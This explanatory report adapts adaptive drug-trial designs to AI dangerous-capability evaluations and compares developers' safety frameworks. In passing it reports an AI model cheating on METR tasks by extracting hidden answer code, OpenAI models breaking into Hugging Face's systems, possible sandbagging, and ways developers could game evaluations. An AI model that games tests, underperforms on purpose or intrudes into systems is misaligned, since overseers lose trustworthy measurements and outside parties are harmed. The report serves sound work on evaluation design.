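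Sometimes no single score is defensible. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on METR's software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It published all three figures but considered none of them robust. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

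## Who sees the interim result and who decides on the extension

The promising-zone calculations assume that the rest of the trial runs as it would have if nobody had seen the interim result. This assumption can fail even when the investigators follow the written rule exactly. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing poorly may recruit fewer patients, choose different ones, or try less hard to keep them in the trial, and no pass mark can correct for these changes. Drug trials therefore restrict who may see the interim result.

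### How a drug trial keeps the result confidential

ICH describes the usual arrangement in its draft guideline on adaptive trials. Before the trial starts, the sponsor writes down when the interim look will happen, the formula for the new sample size, the smallest and largest sizes allowed, and the final test. Most of this goes in the trial protocol. The data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts with no other role in the trial. A separate charter sets out what reports the committee receives, when it meets, how it keeps results confidential and how it makes recommendations. The sponsor also discusses the rule with the committee in advance, so that any objections come up before the committee sees the data.

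The look then goes like this:

1. The trial team checks and cleans the data, and may lock the database so that nobody can alter it.
2. A separate group of statisticians, ideally from an outside organisation, calculates the interim result. They don't sit on the committee or work on any other part of the trial.
3. The committee reviews the results, including any safety problems, and decides what to recommend.
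4. The committee passes its recommendation to a few people at the sponsor who are separate from the trial team. For an extension, this can be a single number, such as 624 patients.
5. The sponsor recruits the extra patients without seeing the result behind the number.

If the committee recommends stopping early, the sponsor may see the main results, because it has to decide whether to agree. ICH expects a compelling reason for any other access, and a detailed record of who saw what.

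After the trial, the sponsor gives the regulator the interim results, the committee's minutes and an explanation of any departure from the plan. The sponsor also compares the patients and results from before the interim analysis with those from after it, since a large difference may mean that people began running the trial differently.

### Working back from the new sample size

Someone has to know the new recruitment target, and the target itself can reveal the result. In the schizophrenia trial, the formula calls for fewer patients the better the interim result is, so every total between 442 and 884 matches exactly one result. Anyone who knows the formula can run it backwards:

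| New total | Interim z₁ | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 884 | 1.17 to 1.29 | 1.22 to 1.34 points |
| 624 | 1.5 | 1.56 points |
| 477 | 1.7 | 1.77 points |
| 442 (no change) | below 1.17 or above 1.76 | below 1.22 or above 1.84 points |

The trial gives away least when it stays at 442 patients, because the result could then be either poor or very good.

The FDA warns that even without doing the calculation, doctors and patients may take an increase in sample size as a sign that the drug is working less well than expected, which could slow recruitment and endanger the trial.

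ICH suggests using a rule with few possible sample sizes, so that many interim results lead to the same total. If the schizophrenia trial had grown to 687 patients after every promising result, an outsider would have learned only that the observed difference was between 1.22 and 1.84 points. The trial would not have lost power. If the true difference is 1.6 points, a trial in the promising zone would have about an 83% chance of success, compared with 82% under the original rule, which also averages 687 patients there. The original rule's finer adjustments mostly respond to chance variation in the interim result, which is part of Jennison and Turnbull's case against it.

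The sponsor can also put the formula in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter instead of in the protocol. Or it can hide the size of the change from participating hospitals by telling them only that recruitment has not reached its target, or by giving each one its own target. These measures make the interim result harder to work out, but staff who order the extra drug supplies will still know that the trial has grown.

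Another option is to base the new sample size on something other than the drug's effect. PANDA describes CARISA, a trial of the angina drug ranolazine, in which the investigators planned to measure halfway through the trial how much patients' exercise times varied. They had assumed a standard deviation of 80 seconds and would recalculate the sample size if that was wrong. Someone who worked backwards from the new size could learn how much exercise times varied but not whether the drug worked.

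### What regulators ask for

In a reply to critics that Edwards and colleagues cite, Mehta defended never letting a promising-zone trial shrink below its planned size. He pointed out that under the FDA's 2010 draft guidance on adaptive trials, sponsors should re-estimate the sample size only to increase it. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs* (Mezher, 2019) reports that the 2019 guidance replaced the 2010 draft.

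In its 2019 guidance, the FDA accepts designs that change in response to the interim effect, but expects the sponsor to specify the exact rule before the trial starts. It also strongly recommends that only qualified people who are independent of the trial team see the comparison between treatments. The committee may occasionally depart from the rule, provided the plan allows for this, lists the likely reasons, and uses a final test that stays valid after a departure.

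ICH generally recommends such a test for every trial that re-estimates its sample size, and gives the weighted test as an example. Mehta and Pocock's design instead uses the ordinary test, which can become slightly too lenient if the committee recommends a smaller extension than the rule calls for, for instance because it is worried about a side effect.

ICH also asks sponsors to compare the design with simpler alternatives, including a non-adaptive trial, and to consider whether an enlarged trial could succeed with an effect too small to matter. In the schizophrenia trial, the smallest observed difference that would be significant is 1.40 points with 442 patients and 0.99 points with 884. The investigators had considered a true difference of 1.6 points worth detecting, so they would need to say whether patients would benefit from a drug that improved scores by only 1 point.

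The concern applies less to AI tests. When an evaluator extends the 200-run test to 400 runs, the pass mark falls from 26% to 24%, but both marks are above the 20% threshold that the developer has already decided is important.

Industry groups have broadly welcomed the draft. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* quotes ACRO, which represents companies that run trials for drug makers, as saying the lack of an international guideline had been a hurdle. Another comment was that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to non-adaptive trials.

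The E20 guideline still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. The guideline ICH adopted in June was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) names three efficacy guidelines on which ICH reported progress at that meeting, but E20 is not among them. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH adopted a guideline on the stability of medicines in November. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final version of E20, so the FDA's 2019 document, which is not legally binding, still applies in the US.

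### The record of real trials

Published reports of trials that use the promising-zone rule often leave out important details. Of the 30 trials that Edwards and colleagues found, only eight clearly reported both limits of the zone. After contacting investigators, the reviewers could list limits for 19 trials, although one lower limit was still missing. The lower limits ranged from a conditional power of 30% to 71%, and the upper limits from 80% to 95%. The reviewers also excluded 19 records because they could not tell whether the trial had used the promising-zone rule or another method, so more than 30 trials have probably used the rule.

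Edwards and colleagues suggest that sponsors may withhold some details to protect the trial, and that sometimes even the trial team doesn't know the rule until the end. Two trials used the kind of step that ICH suggests, adding a fixed number of patients no matter where in the zone the result fell.

The reviewers had details of the interim decision for 13 completed trials. Seven increased their sample size, four kept it as planned, one stopped early because the drug was working, and one stopped for futility. The median increase was about 12%, far below the typical cap. Two other trials planned to re-estimate their sample size but never did. One had a three-year follow-up, and the other was recruiting very slowly.

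Edwards and colleagues counted these decisions but did not report whether the enlarged trials succeeded. VALOR, the leukaemia trial that was enlarged after a promising interim result, narrowly missed its main goal. It also shows how a contract can reveal an interim result. Adding the extra patients in a single block revealed little about the exact result, but anyone could infer from the public announcement and Royalty Pharma's payment to Sunesis that it was in the promising zone. An evaluator would have the same problem if its funder paid for extra runs only after a promising score, and could avoid it by securing the maximum budget in advance.

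Edwards and colleagues praise the reporting of a Japanese trial of a feedback and retraining system for resuscitating people whose hearts stop outside hospital. While the trial was still under way, the investigators published the zone (conditional power of 50% to 80%), the timing of the interim analysis (after 1,500 patients) and the maximum sample size (5,040 patients). Publishing these details lets outsiders check that the investigators followed the rule, but it also helps anyone who learns the new sample size to work out the interim result, which is why ICH allows sponsors to keep the details confidential.

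An evaluator can get most of both benefits by fixing the rule in advance, keeping it secret during the test, and publishing it afterward. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but if anyone later changes a word, the file will no longer match the published hash.

### What is different about testing an AI model

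Interim scores are harder to hide when there is only one model. In a drug trial with two groups, a doctor can see how every patient is doing and still not know whether the drug works, as long as nobody reveals who is taking it. Even in trials where doctors know who is taking the drug, ICH strongly recommends hiding the totals for each group. A test of one model has no second group, so anyone who sees the graded runs can count the successes. Developers testing their own models often see scores as they arrive. An outside evaluator may have to run the tests on the developer's servers, where the developer can at least count the runs.

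Working out the interim result from the number of added runs is also easier, because successes come in whole numbers. In the 200-run test with a 20% threshold and a look after 100 runs, a developer who knows the rule can tell that the model had exactly 26 successes in the first 100 runs if the evaluator asks for 190 more runs than planned, or 27 if the evaluator asks for 74 more.

The evaluator can hide the exact score by extending to 400 runs after any promising result, which here means 25 to 28 successes. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, and it uses at most 194 more runs than the original rule. Those runs would cost about $1,940 at the $10 that AISI paid on average for a long hacking run. The developer would still know that the model was near the threshold. To hide that too, the evaluator could always book enough access for 400 runs and use any left over for other tests.

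If the score has already reached a pass mark set for the interim look, the developer should hear at once so that it can strengthen its safeguards. Similarly, a drug sponsor hears the main results when the committee recommends stopping a trial. If the score is only promising, the developer can usually wait to hear it until the extra runs finish, which may take only a few days.

Software can also do much of the committee's work in an AI evaluation, which is an advantage over drug trials. If a program can grade the runs, it can also count the successes, apply the rule and report only "stop at 200" or "continue to 400", so nobody has to see the interim score. ICH similarly recommends that sponsors build the rules for assigning patients to treatments into the software, so that their staff need to intervene as little as possible. People still have to decide how to handle a broken tool or a suspicious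 transcript, but they can often do that without knowing the total.

### A written plan and separate teams

An evaluator's plan can follow the list of documents that ICH expects before a trial starts. It should specify:

- the model version, the elicitation setup and the tasks, including their order
- when the look happens, which scores lead to an extension, and how many runs it adds
- the pass mark for each possible number of runs
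- what counts as a spurious failure, and whether the evaluator will rerun it
- who can see the score before the end, and who can approve a departure from the plan

The people who improve the elicitation should not score the final test. They can look at results on development tasks as often as they like. ICH similarly accepts more sponsor involvement in early drug trials because a separate trial will usually confirm the findings. Once the setup is ready, the elicitation team freezes it and hands it to a scoring team, which keeps the held-out tasks and runs the final test. The elicitation team doesn't see the held-out score until testing ends.

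Human graders should not know the running total. Suppose a model has 53 clear or arguable successes in 200 runs, and the pass mark is 52. A grader who knows this can change the test's outcome by marking three arguable answers as failures. Showing graders one answer at a time, without the total, keeps them from knowing which grades would affect the outcome. Disputed grades can go to someone outside both teams, in line with METR's suggestion that a third party check how evaluators handle failures.

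A small organisation that doesn't have enough people for a committee and two teams can manage with two people, one to develop the setup and one to score it, plus a program that applies the rule. If the evaluator works for the developer, the scorer should at least report to someone who isn't responsible for releasing the model.

### A log of every look

The evaluator should record every occasion on which someone sees results, including accidental ones. For the 200-run test, with a single step to 400 runs, the log might look like this:

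| When | Who looked | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 40 runs | an engineer | three runs had timed out; no scores | fixed the fault and restarted all 40 runs |
| after 100 runs | the scoring program | 26 successes | extended the test to 400 runs |
| after 230 runs | a manager at the developer | the running total, on a shared dashboard | the evaluator closed the dashboard and continued |
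| after 400 runs | the scoring team | 97 successes, with a pass mark of 96 | declared that the model had crossed the threshold |

The engineer's repair is harmless because all 40 runs started again, not just those that had failed. It is more worrying that the manager saw the interim result, because the developer could have changed the model or its filters afterwards. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the results from before and after the manager saw it. The model succeeded in 26% of the first 100 runs and about 24% of the next 300. A small drop is normal, since the evaluator extends the test only when the early score is fairly high. If the rate had fallen to 12%, chance would be unlikely to explain it, and the evaluator should find out whether the developer had changed anything before reporting a score.

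## What safety frameworks ask for when a score nears a threshold

The promising-zone rule needs a threshold that a test can measure, but most developers define theirs in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A success rate on 100 hacking tasks is evidence about those abilities, but someone still has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

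METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine cover when or how often to test, and seven cover eliciting a model's full capabilities.

An escalation rule would go further. It would state in advance when an evaluator must add effort, how much, and up to what cap. No such rule appears in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's two frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) or the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, although most of them have a trigger of some kind:

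| Framework | What triggers more work | What follows | Amount and cap | If the result stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | the model reaches an alert threshold | a closer assessment, then a response plan | not fixed | left to judgment |
| OpenAI | its safety advisers want more evidence | a "deep dive" | not fixed | has treated models as having crossed |
| Anthropic | no separate trigger | regular risk reports | not fixed | left to judgment |
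| G42 | preliminary tests cannot rule out the ability | in-depth tests | not fixed | not specified |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes G42's two-stage framework. Its trigger is the simplest of the four because an unclear preliminary result always leads to more testing. Microsoft's framework also has a second stage, a deeper assessment that rates a capability as low, medium, high or critical risk.

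### Google's alert thresholds

Google calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses tests called early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to them. For each level, it also sets an alert threshold, which can be based on test results, expert opinion and other information. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment.

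When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards. If the model is well short of the critical level and the risks are acceptable, Google may simply update the alert threshold.

The alert threshold works like the lower edge of a promising zone, but it has to allow for future progress as well as errors in the test. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a 20% success rate on some set of tasks, and the alert goes off at 15%. With 100 runs, a model whose true rate is 20% has about an 8% chance of scoring below 15% and setting off no alert. With 200 runs, that chance falls to about 3%.

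Weak elicitation is a bigger problem. If a small token budget lowers the model's true success rate from 20% to 15%, a 100-run test misses the capability nearly half the time, and extra runs barely help. Google says it aims to use suitable agent software and computing power so that its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model.

Google also accepts that others may work harder at elicitation than its own evaluators do, so its tests need to be cautious. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into that than it does. There, it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

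In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. Google explains in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that these should help it spot less extreme risks sooner. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research and misalignment. A tracked level is a second, lower threshold with its own safeguards, so reaching one does not commit Google to test harder for the critical level above it.

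Google assesses a new frontier model in full before its first external release. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. To check this, Google may run lighter versions of its early warning tests. A light test is a weak safeguard for a model that was already close to a critical level, because even a small improvement could take the model past that level.

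### OpenAI's deep dives

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework. These tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or recommend a deep dive.

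A deep dive can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations and anything else the group requests. The group decides when to ask for one, even for a model that may be close to a Critical threshold. If the automated scores all fall short of their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. A model that misses an indicative threshold by one point can therefore get the same treatment as one that misses it by thirty.

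That is reasonable only if the indicative thresholds are low enough. OpenAI's Governance Framework explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score on them does not prove the model has it. Used this way, the automated tests are a low-effort screen for choosing which models need the more thorough deep dive. They have to flag nearly every model that might be dangerous, even if they also flag many that aren't.

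OpenAI sets a high standard for elicitation whatever the score. It tests with the most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it should also consider what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

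OpenAI says that if a model may be sandbagging, evaluators should either overcome the sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. It also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives this as an example of the safety margins it applies, not as a rule for every unclear result.

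### The fixed amount that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set elicitation effort at 1% of compute and specified a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling. If a model cost $100 million to train, 1% would be $1 million, which is within the $2 million limit that METR later suggested for one evaluation. But the percentage was the same for every model, however close it was to a threshold.

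Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It had found that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact buffer size. Its evaluators instead had to match the effort expected of potential attackers and estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

The same update introduced a "checkpoint" for models that can act autonomously, set below the level that required new safeguards. A model that reached it would get additional evaluation, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The policy's changelog does not specify how much additional evaluation the model would get.

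In a review of the policy's first year, published with that update, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. One round of tests also finished three days late while staff improved the elicitation. The company then extended the time between assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing this work.

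Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no separate testing step for models near a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it sets out the evidence on its models' abilities and states whether it believes they have crossed any thresholds. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it also publishes an analysis of that model. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but does not say how much.

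Anthropic has also revised the thresholds themselves, changing the one for automated research in April and again in July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both among the changes since the previous report. A model now crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Running more tests can't directly establish whether either condition is met.

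*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is fairly favourable to the rewrite. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2025, Anthropic made the best-known decision about a model near a threshold, under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That version let the company release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even more protection.

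Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold of significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

This policy used a reversed null hypothesis, that a model was above the threshold, so an unclear result led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic could have kept testing in the hope of showing that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it chose to apply the stronger safeguards instead. The follow-up assessment concerned the next level of safeguards, where the model's position relative to the threshold was clearer.

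In a second case, in February 2026, Anthropic decided instead that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research. It admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 months earlier, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

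The extra work therefore went into analysing what the model might do rather than measuring its ability more precisely. This makes sense when the doubt comes from subjective judgments about the threshold, because more runs or a larger token budget would not remove that doubt.

### How OpenAI settled the doubt about Astra

OpenAI's testing of Astra is the clearest case of a developer adding tests until it reached a conclusion. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only the High threshold.

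OpenAI acted before it had a final answer. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It also planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

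OpenAI did not fully treat Astra as Critical. Under its framework, OpenAI halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. While Astra's status was uncertain, the company paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale work. Some of these pauses were also a response to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

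The company reached its verdict 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had evidence of three kinds:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine. Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
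- In work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

The ExploitBench score was already perfect and the answers might have leaked, so OpenAI needed new tasks rather than more runs. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the threshold doesn't depend on that rate. A model is very unlikely to break out of a hardened browser by luck, so one verified success is strong evidence that it has the ability. OpenAI still had to judge whether successes against a few such targets showed that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems.

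*Path to Astra* gives no figure for the staff time or tokens used in the extra tests and mentions no cap on either. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In the system card, the technical document published with the release, OpenAI (2026) describes the model as its first to reach the Critical level.

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards before anyone had established that their models were over the threshold. Anthropic left open whether Claude Opus 4 was over it, while OpenAI kept testing Astra under interim safeguards.

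### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed requirements on elicitation. METR notes that developers who sign it must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what people misusing the model could do. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including weak elicitation. These duties apply whatever the model scores, so a near miss doesn't trigger a set amount of extra work.

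California's SB 53 leaves the testing method to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds and assesses models against them, and must comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law doesn't require an escalation rule, but a developer that included one in its framework would be legally required to follow it.

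What is legally binding therefore depends on which document a developer submits. OpenAI uses its Governance Framework for California, while Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and for the Californian and European rules. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could check whether a developer had added the elicitation effort it promised, provided the promise was specific enough.

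*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, which includes comparing test results with preset thresholds. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54% on risk treatment.

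These scores are for written commitments, not practice, and predate the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. But the review's criticism of phrases such as "as appropriate" still applies. Google promises to involve experts "as needed" when a model reaches an alert threshold, and OpenAI's advisers decide for themselves when to request a deep dive. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to show that either company had done too little.

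## Arguments for and against a duty to add effort

Current frameworks let the developer decide whether an evaluator must keep testing when a result falls near a capability threshold. METR's example protocol comes closest to a duty, because an evaluator who follows it must either rerun the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold. A full duty would also require the developer to provide access, money and time for the extra work. Few writers on AI testing have discussed such a duty directly, so many of the arguments for and against it come from drug trials and economic models of drug approval.

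### Extra effort matters most near the threshold

A model close to a threshold takes far more runs to classify than one well above it. With a threshold of 20%, a test needs about 35 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a true success rate of 40% exceeds the threshold. It needs about 140 runs if the true rate is 30%, 530 at 25%, and 3,200 at 22%.

*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that averages close to a threshold take more samples to classify, however one chooses what to test next. In this problem, someone divides T samples among several unknown averages to sort them into those above the threshold and those below. With any method, the chance of a mistake on some version of the problem is at least about e^(−3T/H), leaving out a smaller term. H is the sum of 1/distance² over all the averages, where distance is measured from the threshold,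 so an average half as far away needs about four times as many samples. An evaluator who divides a fixed number of runs among several dangerous abilities has a similar problem, and should move runs from the clear cases to the close ones.

Arviv and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 1,000 pairs of strong models. They typically needed the full benchmark to separate two models less than 1.2 points apart, but usually used at most 40% of it when the gap was more than 2 points. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for samples that grew as needed.

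The trial calculations similarly show that extending a test helps most when the interim result is intermediate. In the 200-run test with a 20% threshold, extending to 400 runs greatly improves the chance of passing for a model with 26 successes after 100 runs, but barely changes it for a model with 12 or 35.

### Who sets the budget

An evaluator with a preset budget cannot keep testing until the desired result appears, but whoever sets the budget can still influence the result. A model with a true rate of 25%, above the 20% threshold, reaches the pass mark about 21% of the time with 100 runs, 40% with 200 and 70% with 400. A developer that would rather not find a crossing can plan 100 runs and, about four times out of five, truthfully report that the test did not show one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models applicants who choose their trial size by weighing their expected benefit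 against the cost of each extra sample.

Elicitation gives the developer even more room to influence the score. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reports that a model's score on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's tests could not have ruled out that its model was dangerous, though he did not think it was. He also complains that companies rarely explain which results would change their minds. A duty with a written trigger would require them to explain this for scores near a threshold.

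A written rule also limits a developer's discretion when the pressure to release is greatest. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that a developer facing a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. A developer can end up with such a deadline by guessing when rivals will release their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is often unclear who has the final say, or a veto, over actions such as pausing development.

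However, a rigid plan can keep evaluators from fixing a flawed test. The Frontier Model Forum says that recording the method in advance helps prevent evaluators from adjusting their criteria afterwards, but that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A duty to add effort could allow evaluators to repair the test but not to cancel the extension.

### Why a developer may not want the extension

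Drug sponsors usually want to extend a promising trial. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not its drug works. The company keeps testing until the evidence meets the regulator's standard, at which point it applies for approval, or until success looks too unlikely to justify the cost, at which point it gives up.

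Unlike a drug sponsor, an AI developer has an incentive to stop testing after a near miss. If the test has to prove that the model crossed the threshold, a score just below the pass mark already gives the developer the result it wants, and extra runs can only put that result at risk. A drug regulator can therefore simply permit extensions and insist on valid pass marks, but AI evaluators may need a duty to extend.

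The incentive changes if the developer has to prove that its model is below the threshold. With 200 runs, it needs 28 successes or fewer to show that the true rate is below 20%. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail to show this about 61% of the time. With 400 runs and a limit of 64 successes, it would fail only about 26% of the time, so the developer has a good reason to do the extra runs. But it still has no reason to improve elicitation, because that would tend to raise the score. A duty to strengthen elicitation is therefore useful under either burden of proof.

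Disclosure rules can discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms gather more information about their products' risks when they can keep bad results to themselves. A law that made developers publish their results without specifying how hard to test might lead some to test less.

Statisticians have also studied how to design tests around an applicant's incentives. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) considers a trial that costs $10 million. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, the trial loses money on average when approval is worth $100 million, but makes money when approval is worth $1 billion. If the chance is cut to 0.5%, the trial loses money on average even when approval is worth $1 billion.

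Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to companies that can stop a trial whenever they like. They tie the reward to the stake in a betting test. If the drug is ineffective, the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20 and a 1-in-40 chance of reaching 40. For the $10 million trial, a regulator could allow $100 million of sales if the stake reaches 20 and another $200 million if it reaches 40. Each reward is worth at most $5 million on average to a company with an ineffective drug, so the company can't expect a profit no matter when it stops the trial.

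An AI regulator could similarly allow wider release as evidence builds up that a model is below a threshold. But this scheme works only if the developer can't change the success rate being tested. A developer can lower that rate with weak elicitation, so someone else would have to control the elicitation.

Outside evaluators have incentives too. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators may therefore hesitate to ask for two more weeks of testing, and a duty to add effort would make that request routine.

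### Gaming the zone and moving the line

A developer that knows the promising zone starts at 25 successes has a reason to keep the score at 24 or below. It could do so without faking results, by giving the model a smaller token budget. If that lowers the model's true success rate from 26% to 22%, the chance of reaching 25 successes in 100 runs falls from about 63% to 27%.

The duty does not create this problem, because the same trick works against a fixed 200-run test, where it cuts the chance of passing from about 53% to 10%. Evaluators could borrow two defences from drug trials by having different people prepare and score the test, and by keeping the exact zone confidential until testing ends. They could also extend one in ten of the tests that fall below the zone, chosen at random, using an adjusted pass mark. This would add about 20 runs per test on average, and a developer could not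 be sure that a low score would end the testing.

An outside auditor could instead look for the tasks where a low score seems most suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any time, while still controlling the false-alarm rate. Auditors using it can sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 cases. The method looks for kinds of input on which an AI system performs badly, but it could be adapted to look for kinds of task on which a model is dangerously good. An audit that finds a weakness proves that it exists, but passing the audit shows only that this auditor didn't find one, unless the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that existed.

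Another objection is that the zone just replaces one arbitrary line with another. Suppose a model has a true rate of 28%. If it has 24 successes at the interim look, the test stays at 200 runs and has about a 54% chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold. With one more success, which could be luck, the test grows to 400 runs and the chance rises to about 96%.

Jennison and Turnbull's rule deals with this better than the original promising-zone rule. It starts adding runs at lower scores, and at the edge of its zone the extra runs are only just worth doing. By the rule's own measure, a model that scores just outside the zone therefore loses little by not getting them. The drawback is that the evaluator has to use an adjusted pass mark. Any rule will still draw a line somewhere, but this one only affects whether a model gets extra testing, whereas the capability threshold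 affects its safeguards.

### Models far below the threshold

Extra effort may raise some low scores the most. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. At the smaller budget, it would look safe under a rule that considered only closeness to a 20% threshold. A projection trigger could flag it if the evaluator had scores from at least two budgets.

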